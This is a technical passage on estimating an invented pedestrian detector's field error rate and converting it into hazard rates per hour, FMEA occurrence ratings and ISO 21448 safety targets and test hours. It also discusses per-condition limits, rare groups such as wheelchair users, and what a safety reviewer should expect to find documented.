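Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, do allow failures. They describe the shares of the cells with a Dirichlet distribution and each cell's failure rate with a beta distribution, which suits quantities between 0 and 1. Combining the two gives a probability distribution for the overall failure rate, which a team can use to find the chance that the rate exceeds a target. In one of their examples, a web service fails five times in 4,000 requests. Its expected failure rate is 0.26% under one profile and 0.52% under another that makes the least reliable type of request four times as common.

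For the invented detector, uncertainty about the profile raises the standard error of the field error rate only from 0.133 to 0.135 percentage points if the 2,000 field encounters are independent. If they carried only as much information as 30 independent ones, the standard error would be 0.22 points. Earlier studies that Pietrantuono and colleagues review disagree about how much an inaccurate profile matters. Musa found that the error in the reliability estimate was nearly always less than a fifth of the error in the profile, while others found that it grew in proportion to the profile error. Both results are possible because the effect depends on how much the error rates differ between cells.

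If the profile changes over time, Pietrantuono and colleagues run several models, some using all past observations and others only recent ones. They keep the model that best predicts the latest shares. In a simulated change, the model without history was more accurate at first, and the model with the full history took many rounds of observation to catch up.

Nothing in their method rules out neural networks, but it assumes that a change of profile affects only the share of inputs in each cell, not the mix of inputs within a cell. They assume this because estimating the probability of every input is infeasible. The assumption fails for the invented detector if a new service area has more unlit roads. They also treat the cells' failure rates as independent, which they acknowledge is a limitation. A dirty camera lens would raise the detector's error rate in all four cells at once, so the calculated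 distribution would be too narrow.

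## Using the estimate for an occurrence rating or a safety target

The invented pedestrian detector's estimated error rate of 0.62% is per encounter. Occurrence scales and safety targets use other units, usually events per hour or per vehicle. A safety target also limits dangerous behaviour of the whole car, not just errors by the detector. To use the estimate, the team therefore also needs to know how often the cars meet pedestrians and how often a miss makes the car behave dangerously.

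### From misses to a rate per hour

Suppose the cars meet six pedestrians an hour, and one miss in 500 leads to hazardous behaviour, such as not slowing down for somebody who may step off the kerb. The other misses have no such effect, because the pedestrian is far from the car's path or another sensor detects them. The rate of hazardous behaviour is then

$$R = 6 \times 0.00622 \times \frac{1}{500} \approx 7.5 \times 10^{-5} \text{ per hour}$$

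or 7.5 cases per 100,000 hours. The 95% interval for the field error rate, 0.36% to 0.88%, becomes 4.3 to 10.6 cases per 100,000 hours.

This interval leaves out any uncertainty in the two new figures. If the ratio of one in 500 came from three hazardous cases in 1,500 simulated misses, its 95% interval would run from about one in 2,400 to one in 170. That uncertainty alone would give a range of 1.5 to 22 per 100,000 hours for the rate, which is much wider than the range from the detector's test data.

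The ratio can also differ between conditions. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) modelled a car that moves between eight states, defined by whether it is driving fast or slowly, whether it is at an intersection, and whether it must brake for a hazard. They estimated how often cars change state from recordings of human drivers. They then had the perception system overlook hazards in one braking state at a time, with the same probability for each state (one in 1,000 or one in 10,000). In fast driving, these failures caused more accidents between intersections than at them. In slow driving, they caused more accidents at intersections.

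A single ratio for all four cells is therefore a simplification. If one miss in 200 led to hazardous behaviour in night rain, where wet roads lengthen braking distances, and one in 500 did elsewhere, the total would be 11.1 per 100,000 hours instead of 7.5. A team that knows the ratio for each cell should multiply it by that cell's frequency and error rate, then add the results.

### Probability classes and occurrence scales

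The fault-tree method from the PEGASUS project ends by sorting hazards into probability classes. Each of its example classes spans a factor of 100 or more, and one runs from 1 to 100 cases per 100,000 hours. The estimate of 7.5 and the whole range from 1.5 to 22 fall into this class, so uncertainty about the detector or the ratio would not change the class.

An occurrence rating in failure mode and effects analysis needs another conversion. The reference card *Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA*, revised in 2002, uses failures per thousand vehicles over their design life. On this scale, a rating of 1 means at most 0.01 failures, 5 means two, 9 means 50, and 10 means 100 or more. If each car drives 8,000 hours in its life, 7.5 cases per 100,000 hours amount to about 0.6 cases per car. About 450 cars per thousand would behave hazardously at least once, so the rating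 is 10.

The rating would still be 10 at the lower end of the detector's uncertainty interval, for any design life above about 1,200 hours. But the raw test-set error of 0.35% would also give a 10, as would a detector with a fifth of the estimated error rate. The rating therefore can't show the team whether a new version of the detector is better. The scale suits parts that break once, whereas a detector can err many times over the life of the car.

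Correcting the mix of conditions can matter more for a single cause. The cause "Detector misses a pedestrian in night rain" would affect about 38 cars in a thousand if night rain were as rare in the field as in the test set. That lies between the values for ratings 8 and 9, and Accendo Reliability advises teams to use the higher rating, here 9. Using the field share of night rain raises the estimate to about 175 cars in a thousand and the rating to 10.

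Other scales use failures per sample. iGrafx's *FMEA Risk Priority Ranking Reference* gives one from AIAG that rates one failure in 20 as 7, one in 400 as 5 and one in 15,000 as 3. The reference calculates the rating from the numbers of errors and samples, so the result depends on what the team counts as a sample.

| What the team counts | Frequency | Rating on the AIAG scale |
|---|---|---|
| Misses per encounter | 1 in 161 | 6 |
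| Hazardous behaviour per encounter | 1 in 80,000 | 3 |
| Hazardous behaviour per hour | 1 in 13,400 | 4 |
| Cars with hazardous behaviour in 8,000 hours | 1 in 2.2 | 10 |

All four rows describe the same detector. A rating of 3 and a rating of 10 would lead to very different priorities, so the unit has to appear next to the rating.

### Comparing the rate with a safety target

Comparing the estimate with a numerical target leaves much less room for error than assigning a rating. Suppose the target is at most 10 cases of hazardous behaviour per 100,000 hours. The estimate of 7.5 is below the target, but the upper confidence limit of 10.6 is above it. The team has therefore not shown at this confidence level that the detector meets the target, even if the encounter rate and the ratio of one in 500 are exact.

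If the team had used the raw test-set error, it would have calculated 4.2 cases per 100,000 hours, with an upper limit of 5.6, and the detector would have seemed to pass easily. Correcting for the field mix therefore changes the decision here, although it left the overall occurrence rating at 10.

The target corresponds to a field error rate of 0.83%. Testing another 900 night-rain encounters would lower the upper limit to about 9.7 per 100,000 hours if the measured error rates stayed the same, and the detector would pass. But the limit would rise to 11.9 if the original 100 night-rain encounters came from only ten drives, with the correlation assumed earlier. If 0.5% of field encounters resembled nothing in the test data, the worst case would be 13.4, even without sampling error.

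The target must also cover only the detector's share of the car's risk, because a detector allowed the whole permitted risk would leave no room for failures in planning the car's response. In the model of Popov and colleagues, planning failures could cause far more accidents than overlooked hazards. With a one-in-1,000 chance of overlooking a hazard and perfect planning otherwise, the probability of a serious accident in 9,100 hours was about 0.1%. With perfect perception and a planning failure rate of 10<sup>-5</sup>, it was 1.2%. These failure rates were assumptions chosen to explore the model, so the comparison does not show which part of a real car is weaker.

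### The chain from acceptable harm to test effort

ISO 21448 illustrates how to derive such a target from an acceptance criterion, which is a limit on harm. One way to justify that limit is to show a positive risk balance, meaning that the system prevents more harm than it causes.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking. The system may brake unnecessarily no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The limit is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year divided by the number of rear-end collisions. It is cautious because most unnecessary braking does not cause a collision, but too generous in one respect, because the system cannot prevent every rear-end collision counted in the limit.

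For other hazards, the standard's example splits the acceptable rate of harm *A* into four factors:

$$A = R \times P_{E|HB} \times P_{C|E} \times P_{S|C}$$

*R* is the rate of hazardous behaviour. The other factors are the probability that this behaviour happens in a scenario where it can cause harm, the probability that nobody can then prevent the harm, and the probability that the harm is severe. Dividing *A* by these three probabilities gives the tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour.

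Suppose society accepts one serious injury per 10 million hours from missed pedestrians. Suppose also that one in 20 cases of hazardous behaviour happens when a pedestrian steps out, nobody can prevent a collision in a fifth of those cases, and a tenth of the collisions cause serious injury. The three probabilities multiply to one in 1,000, so the tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour is one case per 10,000 hours, the same as the target of 10 per 100,000 hours.

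The last step converts this rate into a test effort τ. If hazardous behaviour follows a Poisson distribution, the number of test hours without any such event that would show the rate to be below *R* at confidence α is

$$\tau = \frac{-\ln(1-\alpha)}{R}$$

At 95% confidence, this gives about 30,000 hours. Testing directly for serious injuries would take 30 million hours, so the three probabilities reduce the effort by a factor of 1,000. If one of those probabilities is twice as high as assumed, the team needs twice as many hours.

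A car that meets the target can still easily fail this test. At the estimated rate of 7.5 per 100,000 hours, the chance of driving 30,000 hours without hazardous behaviour is about 11%. For an 80% chance of passing, the team would have to allow some events and drive roughly 900,000 hours. With the original test set's mix of conditions, the chance of driving 30,000 hours without an event would be 28%, because that mix contains so little night driving.

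Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the distance that road tests require. They found that every method had missing steps or other serious weaknesses, and that none could fully replace road tests.

### Objections to the chain

Putze and colleagues object that the standard's formula conditions the probability of severe harm only on the loss of control, when it depends on everything that happened before the harm, including the hazardous behaviour itself. Suppose 10% of all collisions with pedestrians cause serious injury, but 40% do when the car has not braked at all. For a detector that misses the pedestrian completely, the tolerable rate would then be 2.5 per 100,000 hours instead of 10, and the estimate of 7.5 would be three times the tolerable rate.

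They also object that the formula covers only one hazardous behaviour. If four behaviours could injure a pedestrian and the team gave each the full limit, the total harm could reach four times the acceptance criterion. The team therefore has to divide the limit among the behaviours.

Both objections concern an informative annex, which illustrates the standard but is not binding. Putze and colleagues note that the binding clauses they examined do not require teams to quantify risk, so a team can comply with a qualitative argument. But a team that chooses a numerical acceptance criterion has to quantify the factors that lead to harm, including condition frequencies.

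### What a low average can hide

A weighted error can be low even if the component nearly always fails in a rare condition. Suppose wheelchair users make up 0.1% of the invented detector's encounters, and the detector misses 90% of them. This raises the field error rate from 0.62% to 0.71%, and the rate of hazardous behaviour to 8.5 per 100,000 hours, still below the target. Yet the detector is more than 100 times as likely to miss a wheelchair user as an average pedestrian. Lowering the error rate on dry nights from 1.0% to 0.6% would more than offset the increase, but the detector would still miss 90% of wheelchair users.

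Betschinske and colleagues distinguish the risk in a single scenario from the average risk to society, and consider both necessary. ISO 21448 correspondingly requires that the remaining risk meet the acceptance criteria and that there be "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users". Under the second requirement, a team that knows about the failure to detect wheelchair users could not justify it with a low average risk. But the requirement gives no figure for an unreasonable risk, and it doesn't cover scenarios nobody has discovered.

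Under the standard, a team also cannot dismiss a hazard early just because it is rare. According to Putze and colleagues, the first assessment considers severity and controllability but not exposure. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hands-off driving function that switches on outside its ODD. The paper's ISO 26262 analysis assigned this hazard no safety integrity level, but the remaining risk still had to be assessed under ISO 21448 because the hazard could cause severe injuries and was not controllable in general.

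ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, addresses the same problem at the component level. Patel and Jung explain that if a component meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space, its developers must identify this and tell the developers of the surrounding system. The vehicle manufacturer can then restrict the ODD or add a safeguard, such as a second sensor. The manufacturer would have no reason to do either if it received only the 0.71%.

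### Limits for each condition

One response is to set a limit for each condition. Abbaspour and colleagues describe dividing an overall acceptance criterion into measurable targets for each class of scenario. The simplest version would give all four cells the same limit of 0.83%, which corresponds to the overall target. The team could also set stricter limits for easy conditions and looser ones for hard conditions, as long as their weighted sum stays below 0.83%.

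| Cell | Measured error rate | 95% interval | Result with a 0.83% limit | Possible separate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.3% | Met | 0.3% |
| Day, rain | 0.6% | 0.2% to 1.3% | Undecided | 0.8% |
| Night, dry | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.9% | Undecided | 1.3% |
| Night, rain | 4.0% | 1.1% to 9.9% | Not met | 5.0% |

Each of the four measured rates is below the limit for its condition. Weighted by field shares, the limits add up to 0.825%. But every interval extends above its limit (only slightly for dry days), so the data do not confirm that the component meets any of them. Showing that it meets a limit for each condition takes more evidence than showing that it meets a limit on the average, and every condition the team adds increases the amount needed.

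A single limit can conceal differences between scenarios. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a model that plans a car's path from camera images and explains its decision in words. They added noise to the images from 1,996 recorded drives and found the highest of four noise levels at which the average error in the planned path rose by less than 15%. This limit was 50 over all drives. In four of the six scenarios with at least 30 drives, it was 70, the highest level tested, and in the other two it was 50. The only scenario with a stricter limit, 30, was one in which the car moved slightly to the right, and it had seven drives.

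The single limit was therefore too strict more often than too loose, though the evidence for some scenarios was weak. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj resampled the drives, the limit for stop signals was 70 in only 56% of the resamples.

They also measured how far the planned path changed when noise altered the model's explanation. For stop signals, 11.8% of these changes fell into the two most severe groups, compared with 2.9% for keeping in lane, although the model tolerated more noise at stop signals. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore recommend stating both a noise limit and a severity figure for each scenario. The results are noise thresholds and path deviations for one model, and they cannot replace error rates or injury data. They suggest, however, that failures are not always most severe in the condition where they are most frequent.

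### The case for the average

The expected number of injured people depends on how often each condition occurs. If misses are equally dangerous in every condition, reducing the dry-night error rate from 1.0% to 0.6% prevents slightly more injuries than making the detector perfect for wheelchair users. A rule that always prioritized the condition with the highest error rate could therefore leave more people injured in total.

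Safety standards allow this reasoning to some extent. In the ISO 26262 table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, a hazard that could kill and is hard to control gets the strictest integrity level, D, if exposure is high. The level falls only as far as A if exposure is very low. ISO 21448 also allows teams to consider exposure when deciding how much testing to do.

Another weakness of strict limits for every condition is that the result depends on how the conditions are defined. If the conditions are narrow enough, every detector will fail completely in at least one, perhaps because that condition contains a single pedestrian and the detector missed it. A team could also meet the limits by merging a difficult condition with an easy one.

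The average error rate is easiest to defend when the same people encounter both the high-error and the low-error conditions. Most pedestrians walk in night rain at some time, so a higher error rate there adds a little to the risk of each. A wheelchair user faces the 90% miss rate in every encounter and gains little from the detector's good performance with others. A sensible policy would limit the average to control total harm, and also cap the error rate for known conditions and identifiable groups of people.

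### What a reviewer should find in the file

A reviewer can't judge a figure such as 7.5 per 100,000 hours without the information behind it. For the invented detector, the file should contain:

- the definition of a miss, the unit of exposure, and the source of each conversion factor, including the six encounters an hour and the ratio of one in 500
- the boundaries of the four cells, with the rules that annotators used for night and rain in both the test data and the field data
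- the source and dates of each condition frequency, the fleet and routes it describes, and any adjustment by experts
- the number of encounters, misses and separate drives in each cell, so that 100 night-rain encounters from ten drives do not pass for 100 independent examples
- the estimated share of field encounters that no test covers, the error rate assumed for them, and the effect on the upper limit
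- every known condition or group of road users with a much higher error rate, whatever its share of the total, and the measure taken in response
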